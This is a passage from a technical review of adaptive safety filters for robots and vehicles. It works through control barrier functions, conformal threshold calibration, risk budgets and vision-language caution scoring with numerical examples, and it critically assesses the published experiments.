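The theorem assumes that θ and φ stay constant. Suppose the train has learned that θ is at least 0.95, so it may accelerate with 191 m of track left. If a fault then lowers θ to 0.7, with φ at zero, the train needs about 223 m. If it accelerates at the old threshold, it will pass the stopping point at about 13 m/s, even if it brakes fully from the next cycle on. New readings would reveal the weaker response, but the software would not correct the bound because it accepts only tighter values.

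Designers can avoid this if they know how fast the quantity can change. In a third version of the train example, the slope of the track exerts an unknown push that varies from place to place. The designers assume that the push never exceeds 3 m/s² and changes by at most 0.0025 m/s² per metre. A measured bound then loosens as the train moves on. If the push is at most 0.5 m/s² at one point, it is at most 1.0 m/s² after another 200 m.

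The filter uses this limit in two steps. With only the global bound, a train at 30 m/s with 4 m/s² brakes is guaranteed just 1 m/s² of deceleration and needs 450 m to stop. Over that distance, the push can grow by at most 1.125 m/s², so if it is at most 0.5 m/s² now, it cannot exceed 1.625 m/s² before the train stops. The train is therefore guaranteed 2.375 m/s² of deceleration and needs only about 190 m. In the aircraft task, the other aircraft's speed likewise varies over time, with a known maximum acceleration.

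The guarantee therefore covers gradual change within a stated limit, but not a sudden fault outside it. In the tasks with varied conditions, the software also discards its bounds at the start of each run and receives a new budget. Doing this mid-journey would be harder, because the train may already be too close to the stopping point for the wider bounds.

A filter can also discard old measurements. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, point out that standard adaptive versions of the control barrier function have the same weakness as the train's bounds, because their range of possible values shrinks with each measurement and does not widen again when conditions change. Their own filter stores thousands of models of the machine, each with different values for factors such as wind and payload. In every cycle it ranks the models by how well they predicted the last few steps. It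 then accepts only actions that are safe according to every model whose error is close to the lowest. In the main simulation it uses only the last five steps, a tenth of a second, so measurements from before a change soon stop affecting the ranking.

In simulation, a drone with an unknown payload had to fly through five gates while the wind reversed direction. The filter brought the drone safely to its goal from all 26 random starting points, while three adaptive alternatives succeeded in 62% to 88% of runs. A filter built for the worst case never broke a safety limit, but the drone never reached the goal because it climbed out of the area. Widening the tolerance, so that the filter accounts for more models, increased the typical minimum distance to an obstacle from 17 cm to 27 cm. In tests with a real drone in a fan's wind, the filter stayed within its limit in all eight flights, while the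 same filter with a fixed model broke it in six of eight.

AL-Sunni and colleagues can prove safety only if the retained models include one at least as pessimistic as the truth and some available action satisfies all of them. Neither condition is guaranteed. When no action satisfied all the models, their software applied the original command, and every collision they observed with the three alternatives came after this happened.

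### Conformal calibration and the safe actions it refuses

No proof gives bounds for setting a learned safety function's threshold, so engineers have to set it from a record of the function's mistakes. The usual method is conformal calibration, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* gives a worked example. In a simulated maze, a planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and a filter gives each proposed push a danger score. The researchers took 598 pushes that had proved dangerous, sorted their scores and put the threshold at the 11th lowest. The filter refuses any push that scores at or above it. If the next dangerous push resembles the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of 599 places in the ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is 11 in 599, just under 2%.

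This limits how many dangerous actions the filter accepts, but not how many safe ones it refuses. The study measures that conservatism by grouping similar situations and actions into cells and calculating the overlap, which is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse a dangerous action only by refusing everything in that action's cell. If 44 of 100 safe actions share a cell with a dangerous one, such a filter must refuse at least those 44 to block every recorded dangerous action.

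The overlap was 44% to 46% for the design with a separate encoder for safety, and at least 94% for the two designs that relied on the planner's own world model. A trained filter refuses fewer actions because it can make finer distinctions than one decision per cell. The design with the separate encoder was again the least conservative. At the 2% level, its filter refused 16% of safe pushes, and the others refused 30% and 32%. With that filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, as many as with no filter, compared with 39% and 32% with the others. The filter also cut the share of runs that ended in a collision from 48% to 7%. The other two cut it to 4% or less, partly because they stopped the ball so often.

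The gap between the designs depends on how strict the calibration is. At a level of 0.2%, the filter on the planner's latent rejected 67% of safe pushes, and the filter with the separate encoder rejected 28%. At 20%, all three rejected about 4%. These figures come from one maze and one world model.

The 2% rate is again only an average over all kinds of danger. The filter on the planner's latent accepted 1.8% of dangerous pushes overall, but 15% of those in which the danger came from a block placed at random in each run. The latent had lost the block's position, and changing the threshold cannot restore that information.

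### Raising the threshold after optimistic predictions

Conformal calibration requires that new cases resemble the calibration cases and that the order of the cases makes no difference. A moving machine breaks both conditions, since each state follows from the last and the surroundings change. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès published adaptive conformal inference, a version for data that arrive in sequence. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses it to build a safety filter called Adaptive Conformal Filtering.

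The filter uses the kind of learned safety function described earlier, which is positive for states from which the system can stay safe. An ordinary filter accepts the main controller's action if its predicted value is at least a fixed threshold ε, and otherwise hands control to the backup. Adaptive Conformal Filtering adds an allowance q to that threshold. One step after each action, the software observes the resulting state and calculates what the predicted value should have been. It then records the size of any overestimate, or zero if the prediction was too low, because underestimating safety is not dangerous.

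The allowance is a percentile of all the overestimates so far. If q is the 80th percentile, the prediction has been wrong by more than q about 20% of the time. The filter selects the percentile with a number α(t), so that q is the value that a share α(t) of past overestimates exceeded. After each step it updates this number:

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the error rate the designers aim for, and λ controls how quickly the filter reacts. The term err(t) is 1 if the latest overestimate was larger than the allowance, and 0 if not. In one experiment, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. A step without an error then raises α(t) by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and a step with an error lowers it by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the changes cancel out when one step in five is an error.

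Suppose the record holds 99 overestimates, evenly spaced from 0.01 to 0.99. Leaving out the new entries for simplicity, a few steps might go like this:

| Step | α(t) | Allowance q | New overestimate | Error? | α(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | No | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.40 | No | 0.14 |

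After two errors, the allowance has risen from 0.79 to 0.87, so the main controller needs a better predicted value to keep control. If α(t) falls close to zero, which takes five errors in a row starting from 0.20, the filter sets the allowance to infinity and the backup takes over regardless of the prediction.

Gibbs and Candès proved a limit on the error rate that holds whatever the data do. After T steps, the share of errors differs from α by at most

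(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + λ)/(λT).

With a starting value α(1) of 0.2 and the settings above, this is 17/T. Over 1,000 steps, errors can make up at most 21.7% of the total. Over 100 steps the limit is 37%, and over 20 steps it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The limit applies only to the total number of errors, so they can come all at once. A thousand steps with 200 errors meet the 20% target whether the errors are spread evenly or bunched together in the worst part of the drive. Errors are likely to bunch after a sudden change, when the record contains only small overestimates from calmer conditions. If the predictions have not been too optimistic for a long time, α(t) can drift up to 1 and the allowance down to zero. From there, about 25 errors in a row can occur before the backup takes over, and one badly timed error may be enough to crash a car.

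An error here means that the prediction was too high by more than the allowance, which does no harm if the car is far from any obstacle. Huriot and colleagues derive from the limit that, in the long run, the main controller's actions will take the learned value below ε in at most a fraction α of all steps. They call this a soft guarantee, and they do not assume that the backup is safe either.

### Two tests against a fixed threshold

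The first test used a simulated car with an overhead view of its surroundings, which had to steer past two obstacles towards a goal. The main controller ignored the obstacles. The researchers compared the adaptive filter with one that used only the fixed threshold ε, set to the value that had worked best for the fixed filter. They then disturbed the steering, the speed or both. The speed, for instance, varied at random between zero and twice its training value. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps.

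| Condition | Unsafe steps, fixed | Unsafe steps, adaptive | Backup steps, fixed | Backup steps, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Steering disturbed | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Speed disturbed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Both disturbed | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The car reached all its goals with either filter. The relative improvement was largest in familiar conditions and smallest, at about 30%, when both speed and steering varied, although the paper presents the method as most useful in unfamiliar conditions. The adaptive filter also used the backup more in every case. A higher fixed threshold would also have increased backup use, but the researchers did not test one, so some of the improvement may come from greater strictness alone.

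The second test gives better evidence that the adjustment itself helps. A simulated car using camera images had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. Each filter had 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Backup steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
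| Adaptive, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.3 | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At α = 0.2, the adaptive filter used the backup slightly less than the fixed one but had about a quarter as many unsafe steps, so it must have intervened at better moments. At α = 0.1, unsafe steps fell to a seventh, while goals per run fell from 1.16 to 0.80. The number of goals shows no steady trend across the other settings, and with so few per run, the differences may be chance. The car reached almost six goals without a filter, so adding any filter reduced the number of goals far more than the choice between filters did.

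The soft guarantee explains little of this result. At α = 0.2, it allows about 200 unsafe steps in 1,000, and even the fixed filter, which has no guarantee, had only 140. The adaptive filter did much better than its guarantee requires, but this was observed in one simulator and may not hold elsewhere.

In both tests, "unsafe" means that the learned safety function gave a value below the required level. The researchers did not count collisions with obstacles. The filter is therefore evaluated with the same function it relies on, and the table omits any hazard that the function fails to detect.

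The same weakness affects the updates. The filter detects overestimates by comparing the prediction for one step with a value that depends largely on the function's output for the next. If the function is wrong in the same way both times, the two agree and the allowance does not rise. For example, if the function gave a value of about 5 at each step on a stretch where the true value was −1, the filter would record almost no overestimate until the car was close enough to an obstacle for the measured distance to lower the result. Huriot and colleagues assume that the errors they can observe go together with real changes in safety, which is plausible for a disturbed steering system but less so for an obstacle the camera cannot see.

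### Thresholds from traffic and a budget of risk

The safety budget in the train example is a probability of being wrong. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) uses the term for the total risk a car may take during a drive. An action's risk is higher the closer it brings the car to other vehicles. The threshold for the next action is the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining steps, and the filter lowers it when traffic is dense or changing quickly.

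With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the first action may use at most 0.1. If the car has used 8 after 50 steps, the threshold falls to 2/50 = 0.04. If it has used only 2, the threshold rises to 8/50 = 0.16. This keeps the total within the budget as long as an action within the threshold is always available. But two cars in identical traffic can have thresholds that differ by a factor of four because of what happened earlier, even though a close pass is just as dangerous for both. The traffic adjustment responds to the present situation and can only tighten the threshold.

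Across four simulated driving tasks, the filter reduced the collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The only baseline was the same learned controller without a filter, so the result shows that having a filter helped, but not whether adjusting its threshold did.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) includes the missing comparison. Its method combines the budget with traffic-dependent limits on gaps and closing speeds, and tightens them before a forecast change arrives. In a simulated motorway merge under strongly changing conditions, safety violations averaged 165 without constraints, 4.76 with fixed constraints and 1.55 with adaptive ones. The corresponding rewards were 177.6, 119.5 and 109.7.

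The adaptive version was safer than the fixed one but earned about 8% less reward. Stricter fixed constraints might have produced a similar trade-off, but the paper does not test them. The software also read the traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the sensor noise directly from the simulator. A real car would have to estimate all three, with errors like those of the road classifiers. Whenever it mistook dense traffic for light traffic, its limits would be too loose.

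## Adjusting how fast a system may approach a limit

The schemes described so far move the boundary between safe and unsafe. A safety filter can also leave the boundary fixed and change how quickly the machine may approach it. Filters based on control barrier functions have a parameter for this, usually written α (alpha), and two recent systems adjust it while a robot is moving.

### The approach-speed rule

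A control barrier function is a quantity h, calculated from the state, that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In the simplest case, h is the distance left to a wall. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the method to a theorem from the 1940s, which proves that a system stays in the safe set if h never falls while the system is on the boundary. That condition does not restrict a robot until it reaches the wall. Some later methods forbade h to fall anywhere, which is safe, but the robot could then never get closer to the wall than it already was. The rule now in use is a compromise:

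dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative while the robot approaches. The rule caps the approach speed at α times the distance left. With 2 m left, α = 0.5 allows 1 m/s and α = 2 allows 4 m/s. The cap falls to zero at the wall. A robot that starts 2 m away and always moves at its cap would be 74 cm from the wall after two seconds with α = 0.5, and 4 cm from it with α = 2, but it would never arrive. If a gust pushes the robot 10 cm past the limit, h becomes negative, and with α = 2 the rule makes it return at 0.2 m/s or faster.

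If the learned controller proposes moving towards the wall at 3 m/s from 2 m away, a filter that corrects actions as little as possible reduces the speed to 1 m/s when α = 0.5 and leaves it unchanged when α = 2. Movement along the wall does not change h, so the rule does not limit it. Around an obstacle, a lower α makes the robot slow down or turn aside earlier.

### Why α is not only a matter of comfort

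The choice of α affects safety as well as driving style. Every positive value brings the permitted speed to zero at the wall, but the proof assumes that the machine can always carry out some permitted action, and real brakes are limited. Suppose they can slow the robot by at most 2 m/s². Stopping from 4 m/s then takes 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 m. With 2 m left, α = 2 still permits 4 m/s, and a robot moving at that speed will hit the wall at 2.8 m/s even under full braking.

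Under this rule, the cap on approach speed is α times the gap. The gap shrinks at the approach speed v, so the cap falls at a rate of αv, and a robot moving at its cap has to brake at that rate.

| Distance left | α | Speed allowed | Braking needed to stay under the cap | Distance needed to stop at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.5 | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.25 m |
| 2 m | 2 | 4 m/s | 8 m/s² | 4 m |
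| 0.8 m | 2 | 1.6 m/s | 3.2 m/s² | 0.64 m |

In the last row, the robot can still stop in time, but no action it can take satisfies the rule. Engineers call such a state infeasible because the filter's optimisation has no solution. What the robot does next depends on how its programmers chose to handle that case.

To avoid infeasibility in this example, α must be no larger than the available braking divided by the top speed. For the car from the stopping example, with a top speed of 20 m/s, this limit is 0.4 on a dry road and 0.1 on ice. With α = 0.4, the car needs a gap of 50 m at 20 m/s, twice its stopping distance. At 10 m/s it needs 25 m, four times its stopping distance. A fixed α that suits the top speed therefore becomes more conservative as the car slows down, which is a reason to adjust it.

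Designers can instead define h as the gap minus the stopping distance, v²/2b. Full braking then keeps h constant and satisfies the rule for every positive α. Only with such an h is α just a matter of comfort. Ames and colleagues generalise this by defining h as the smallest margin that would occur during a backup manoeuvre. This margin is difficult to calculate for complicated machines, so many designers use the plain distance to an obstacle and rely on α to make up for what that distance leaves out.

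In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) calls an unverified function of this kind a "candidate" and measures what happens when α is too high. A simulated robot with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² crossed a 10 m square containing ten obstacles. The controller set the robot's acceleration, not its speed, so the filter applied the rule in two stages, first to limit the speed and then to limit how quickly the speed could approach that limit. The table gives the share of 100 runs that ended in a collision, then the share that became infeasible.

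| α (both stages) | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 3 | 0% / 0% | 33% / 4% | 30% / 5% |
| 4 | 17% / 0% | 68% / 4% | 60% / 8% |
| 5 | 50% / 1% | 82% / 2% | 74% / 7% |

With α = 3, the robot had no collisions at 1 m/s but collided in about a third of runs at 3 m/s. With a simpler filter that only checked whether its predicted position two steps ahead was clear, it collided in 87% to 93% of runs. Kim points out that the absence of collisions at the low settings does not prove those settings valid, since they might still fail with another arrangement of obstacles.

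Kim also repeated the test with robots whose software commands velocity directly, and none of them collided at any setting. In that model a robot can stop instantly, so it can avoid stationary obstacles. Kim warns that many published demonstrations use such robots and are little evidence of how machines with inertia would behave. Even these robots can still collide with moving obstacles, because h can fall while the robot stands still. In another simulation, with 20 moving obstacles, a learned controller for a velocity-commanded robot collided in 19.4% of 500 runs without a filter and in 10.8% with one.

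### Trying out values before using them

*Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Parwana and Panagou, 2023) gives conditions under which a system with several constraints can change α during operation and still have at least one permitted action. It leaves the formula for changing α to the designer. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) describes Online Adaptive CBF (OA-CBF), which instead selects a new value in each control step, using neural networks to evaluate a batch of candidates.

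The software first samples values close to the current one and discards any that the present state already violates. An example in an earlier paper, *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2024), shows why this check is necessary. A robot is 1 m from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m per time step. The paper classifies α = 0.1 as valid because the robot can accelerate enough to satisfy the second stage of the rule. But whatever the robot does, it will be 1 m beyond the wall after the next step. The check would have rejected this value because the first stage allows only 0.1 m per step.

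For each remaining candidate, three neural networks then predict a risk score, which rises as the robot comes closer to breaking the rule, and how long the robot would spend making little progress towards its goal. The researchers trained the networks on simulated runs with random starting states, obstacles and values of α, and gave a large risk penalty to runs that included a collision or became infeasible.

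A candidate value has to pass two tests. The three networks must roughly agree about it, because disagreement suggests a situation unlike those in training. The risk predicted by the most pessimistic network, averaged over the worst 5% of outcomes, must also be acceptable. Of the values that pass both tests, the software applies the one predicted to lose the least time.

Conformal calibration sets the limit on disagreement so that about 95% of runs like those in training stay within it. This controls how often the software flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how often it fails to flag an unfamiliar one.

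Each accepted value must be forecast to keep the robot safe for longer than the time until the next update, so the forecasts overlap. This keeps the robot safe as long as the forecasts are right and every update finds an acceptable value. An update may not find one, because a robot can stay safe throughout one forecast and still end in a state where no candidate value would keep it safe. The researchers reduce this danger by training on runs long enough to reach the goal, but their published algorithm has no rule for when every candidate fails.

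### OA-CBF against fixed settings

Kim and colleagues compared OA-CBF with a low and a high fixed α on four simulated machines, with 100 runs each. Failures in the table include both collisions and infeasible steps, which the paper does not report separately. The times are averages over the runs that reached the goal.

| Machine | Fixed low α | Fixed high α | OA-CBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0% failed, 31.1 s | 39% failed, 10.3 s | 0% failed, 10.8 s |
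| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 1% failed, 29.2 s | 4% failed, 11.6 s | 0% failed, 16.8 s |
| Drone moving in three dimensions | 0% failed, 24.6 s | 21% failed, 12.5 s | 0% failed, 15.1 s |
| Car among moving obstacles | 0% failed, 19.9 s | 84% failed, 4.2 s | 1% failed, 9.8 s |

For the wheeled robot, OA-CBF was nearly as fast as the high setting and failed as rarely as the low one. With the low setting, the car never collided but reached its goal in only 85% of runs, compared with 99% with OA-CBF.

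The two fixed settings are extremes. For the wheeled robot, the low one lets the margin shrink by 1% per control step of 0.05 seconds, and the high one by 35%. The comparison includes no value in between, and in Kim's own experiment a moderate α led to no collisions at any speed. The table therefore shows that adjustment works better than a badly chosen fixed value, but not how much better it would work than a well-chosen one. A result of no failures in 100 runs is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

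A case study of an aircraft changing from forward flight to hovering gives a clearer reason to adjust α. The aircraft starts at 20 m/s and must pass an obstacle before landing. With a low α, it climbs in a large detour to lose speed and lands after 13.5 seconds. With a high α, it runs out of permitted actions near the obstacle and crashes. OA-CBF keeps α low while the aircraft is fast, so it brakes early, then raises α as it slows. The aircraft passes beneath the obstacle and lands after 9.95 seconds. The best α changes with the aircraft's speed during the manoeuvre, although this is a single simulated flight.

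The choice also depends on what data the networks receive about the surroundings. The version in the table receives data on every obstacle within sensor range. A version that received data on only the closest obstacle failed in 11% of runs with the wheeled robot, 11% with the first drone and 2% with the second.

### A vision-language model that scores caution

OA-CBF works with positions, sizes and speeds, so it treats a person the same as a box of the same size in the same place. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, can tell them apart and use general knowledge about how each may behave.

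*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to adjust a robot arm's limits to what it is carrying. The software lists the objects it recognises and prompts the model to label those that need caution, given the arm's load. A laptop needs caution if the arm holds a cup of water but not if it holds a dry sponge. The label determines the α function for that object, and so how fast the arm may approach it. The model's output can also rule out certain positions and movements, such as holding the cup above the laptop or tilting the cup.

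AlphaAdj, described in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026), replaces the yes-or-no label with a score that it updates as the robot drives. It sends the robot's camera image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model that runs on a local computer, and prompts the model to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly a robot should yield to whatever is ahead. The model does not receive distances or speeds.

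The software calculates the score from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible first decimal digit, because waiting for the model to write out a complete answer would take too long. It averages the values these digits stand for, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 50% to the digit 4, 30% to 5 and 20% to 6, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.47.

With each object in the same position, the model scored a cardboard box 0.36, a barrel 0.48, a person 0.51 and a hospital bed 0.55. Two people scored 0.57, and three people spread across the robot's path scored 0.61. Three people standing close together scored 0.54, less than two people did.

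The software then converts the score into α. The highest value it may use is a cap that depends only on geometry and speed. The cap rises from 0.2 near an obstacle to 0.6 at a clearance of 1.5 m or more, and higher speeds lower it, by half at the robot's top speed of 0.5 m/s, though never below 0.2. A score of 0 leaves α at the cap, and higher scores move it towards a minimum of 0.10. At top speed with at least 1.5 m of clearance, for example, the cap is 0.30, and the published formulas give an α of about 0.22 for the box and 0.14 for the person. (These values are not comparable with those in the wall example, because h here is based on the square of the distance.)

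The model takes 0.158 seconds on average to reply, or between nine and ten control cycles of 0.0167 seconds each. AlphaAdj therefore runs the model and the controller asynchronously. The controller sends an image every five cycles and uses the latest score until a new one arrives. Chen and Chandra cite earlier navigation systems that wait 1.75 to 9 seconds for the model's reply before acting.

When the robot swerves around a person, the person may leave the camera's view while still being the nearest hazard. The software therefore keeps the person's score until the robot has passed or another obstacle becomes more urgent. If no new result arrives within 1.8 seconds, the software discards the score and uses the cap alone.

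### Extra clearance and collisions

To isolate the effect of the score, Chen and Chandra placed either a person or a harmless object at the same point in a simulated warehouse and measured how much room the robot left around it. The filters they tested included OA-CBF and PACBF, which also adapts its parameters.

| Filter | Clearance from object | Clearance from person |
|---|---|---|
| OA-CBF | 0.688 m | 0.688 m |
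| Geometric cap alone | 0.963 m | 0.963 m |
| PACBF | 1.052 m | 1.052 m |
| AlphaAdj | 1.141 m | 1.546 m |

AlphaAdj left 0.405 m more room for the person. Its path around the object was 1.4% longer than with the cap alone, while a fixed α low enough to provide a similar reserve made that path 5.0% longer. The saving in path length is real but small. The OA-CBF study lacked this kind of comparison with a suitable fixed setting.

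The extra room matters if the person moves. When a person walked across the robot's path, the robot collided at walking speeds from 0.7 to 0.9 m/s with the cap alone, but avoided collisions from 0.7 to 0.85 m/s with AlphaAdj. At 0.8 m/s, an extra 0.405 m gives the robot about half a second more to react. In another test, the person stood still until the robot was moving, then walked at 0.4 m/s. In every trial, the robot avoided the person with AlphaAdj but collided with the cap alone and with OA-CBF. When three more obstacles were nearby, the robot hit the person with all three alternatives but not with AlphaAdj.

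These results show that the reserve can prevent a collision, but not how often it would. Chen and Chandra varied when and how fast the person moved and report conditions in which AlphaAdj succeeded and the others failed, without giving the share of conditions in which this happened. The constraint as written also treats each obstacle as stationary, so the filter ignores a person's own speed. The comparison omits an obvious alternative, a geometric filter that accounts for that speed, which might have avoided the same collisions without a vision-language model.

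The physical test was a controlled encounter between a person and a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. As the robot approached, the score rose and α fell. The robot went around the person and continued to its goal. This shows that the software works with a real camera and motors. The paper reports no clearances or collision counts, and no runs with another filter.

### Limits stated in words

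A person can also tell the robot what to be careful about. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) presents a filter that accepts instructions such as "move slowly near the sofa" at any time during a drive. The language model GPT-4o converts each instruction into fields for the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speeds. A perception module finds the object and marks it on a map. The filter then simulates many possible movements and looks for one that satisfies the instructions and the ordinary rules against collisions.

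In simulated homes and gardens, with five runs per instruction, the robot reached its goal without breaking any rule in 92% of runs when told not to pass beneath something, and in 90% when told to slow down near something. With a filter that used only geometry, the rates were 52% and 10%. The success rate fell to 73% with combined instructions and to 60% with hints such as "Fruits can fall from the trees". In most of the failures, the robot ran out of time. In a cluttered office, a real robot obeyed an instruction not to go under a standing desk, whereas with the geometric filter it took the shortcut beneath the desk.

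One advantage of the form over AlphaAdj is that someone can read "sofa, 0.3 m/s" and correct it before the robot moves, whereas nobody can tell whether 0.51 is the right score for a particular person. The language model produced a correct form in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. Unlike AlphaAdj, however, this approach depends on instructions to make the robot careful, and few people would think to warn it about everyone who might step into its path.

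Neither system provides a formal guarantee. The filter for spoken or written instructions tries only a limited number of random movements over a short time ahead, so it can miss a safe one. Feng, Zhang and Bansal rely on the robot's ability to stop within a few steps, which works for a slow wheeled robot but would not work for the aircraft in the OA-CBF study.

### When the model misreads the scene

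If AlphaAdj's model mistakes a box for a person, the robot makes a slightly longer detour. Mistaking a person for a box is more serious. If the model gives a person the box's score from the earlier example, α rises from 0.14 to 0.22, and if it gives a score of 0, α rises to the cap of 0.30. However confident the model is, a misreading can remove the extra reserve but cannot make the filter more permissive than geometry and speed allow.

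The remaining protection depends on the quality of the cap. The cap is probably adequate for stationary obstacles, because the robot is slow and its software commands velocity. It is inadequate for moving people, because the cap alone is the same geometric filter the robot was using when it collided with them in the tests. If the model misclassifies a person as harmless, the robot behaves as it did in those tests, in the situation the model was meant to handle.

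The 1.8-second rule has a similar weakness. If the connection to the model fails while the robot is approaching a person, the software discards the person's score after 1.8 seconds and α rises to the cap, which lets the robot approach faster with less information. Using the minimum of 0.10 whenever the score is missing would avoid this, but the robot would then drive slowly during every interruption. The robot can also travel 0.9 m at top speed on an old score before the 1.8 seconds run out.

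A stricter cap would further limit the effect of the error. If a person may walk towards the robot at w metres per second, the robot's own approach speed has to stay below αh − w. If h is simply the distance to the person, α = 0.5 and w = 0.8 m/s, a robot 2 m away could approach at only 0.2 m/s, and closer than 1.6 m it would have to back away. The separation formula for industrial robots also allows for walking speed. With this cap, a low score would remove some of the extra room but not the basic protection. But the filter would have to apply the cap to every obstacle that could be a person, which would lose some of the efficiency the model was meant to provide.

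A better model would make misreadings rarer. On five matched pairs of images, Qwen scored the person an average of 0.14 higher than the object, while GPT-5.6 scored the person 0.80 higher. GPT-5.6, the larger model, was too slow for the robot, so Chen and Chandra could only use it offline. They note that small models are worse at distinguishing people from objects in more crowded scenes, so the reserve may shrink where sudden movements are most likely.

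The filter for instructions keeps the ordinary collision rules in force whatever the language model produces, so a misunderstood instruction cannot switch them off. But if the perception module fails to find the sofa, the robot passes it at full speed. If the module marks too large an area as sofa, the robot may find no way through and stop.

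## Moving from one threshold to another without losing safety

Two thresholds can each be correct in their own mode and still lead to a crash when one follows the other. Suppose the car from the stopping example is travelling at 20 m/s with the lorry 60 m ahead. On a dry road it needs 25 m to stop, so the filter correctly accepts the state. If the road turns to ice at that moment, the car needs 100 m. Even if the filter switches thresholds instantly and the car brakes fully from then on, it hits the lorry at about 12.6 m/s. To stop within 60 m on ice, the car would have had to slow to √(2 × 2 × 60), or about 15.5 m/s, before the road iced over.

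The problem extends beyond cars. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) notes that when a system switches among modes, its state may not stay within bounds even if each mode is stable by itself.

### How long a relaxed threshold has to stay valid

The car can avoid the crash if it knows early enough where the ice begins. Each metre of full braking takes 2b off the square of the speed, which is 16 on a dry road and 4 on ice. If the ice begins x metres ahead, the car can stop before the lorry as long as

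v² ≤ 16x + 4(60 − x).

| Distance to the ice | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 15.5 m/s |
| 5 m | 17.3 m/s |
| 10 m | 19.0 m/s |
| 13.3 m | 20.0 m/s |

At 20 m/s, the car therefore needs at least 13.3 m of dry road, or two thirds of a second's notice, and must brake fully at once. If the next 25 m are certain to be dry, ice beyond that does not matter, because the car could stop before reaching it.

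A filter may therefore use a relaxed threshold if the present mode will last until a recovery is complete. Otherwise, the state when the mode switches must also be safe in any mode that may follow. If black ice could begin anywhere, the car must always be ready for it and may travel at no more than 15.5 m/s when the lorry is 60 m away, the same limit as under a fixed rule for ice. Adjusting the threshold helps only if a map, a forecast or a known limit on how fast conditions change can rule out ice for the next few seconds.

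Jäger and colleagues use the first option in their delivery robot. The robot's curvature estimate has to stay valid for the longest recovery time in the proofs, so an estimate that covers one second of driving is too short if recovery could take three seconds.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) states the second option formally, for a machine that must first reach a target and then stay there. The filter must find a single action that meets the usual safety condition if the mode stays the same and, if the mode changes, puts the next state inside the new mode's certified safe set, whatever disturbance occurs. In that work the state determines the mode, so the filter can compute when a switch would happen, but it cannot predict a switch caused by ice this way.

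When the end of a mode is known, the filter can also calculate how long to wait before intervening. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter called gatekeeper that finds the longest time the main controller can safely continue before the backup takes over. If the car's map shows ice starting 30 m ahead, this kind of calculation lets the main controller continue for 12.5 m, or about 0.6 seconds. Full braking from there would slow the car to 11 m/s at the edge of the ice and stop it just in time.

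### Jumps caused by the switch itself

Switching thresholds can make a machine's state unsafe even when the state itself has not changed. *SL1-Simplex* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020) stores separate vehicle models and safety envelopes for conditions such as dry, wet, snowy and icy roads. Each envelope limits how far the speeds of the car and its wheels may be from their targets, which keeps the wheels from slipping. When the road changes, the targets change too, so the gap between actual and target speeds jumps even though the car is still going the same speed.

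Suppose the target falls from 14 to 12 m/s at the start of a snowy stretch, and the snow envelope allows an error of 3 m/s. The car must be no more than 1 m/s above the old target at the switch. A minimum stay in each mode, or dwell time, can ensure this by giving the car time to settle. Mao and colleagues show that switching among envelopes gives the car more room than any single envelope only if the state lies inside the next envelope at the switch, so the dwell times have to account for the jump in the target.

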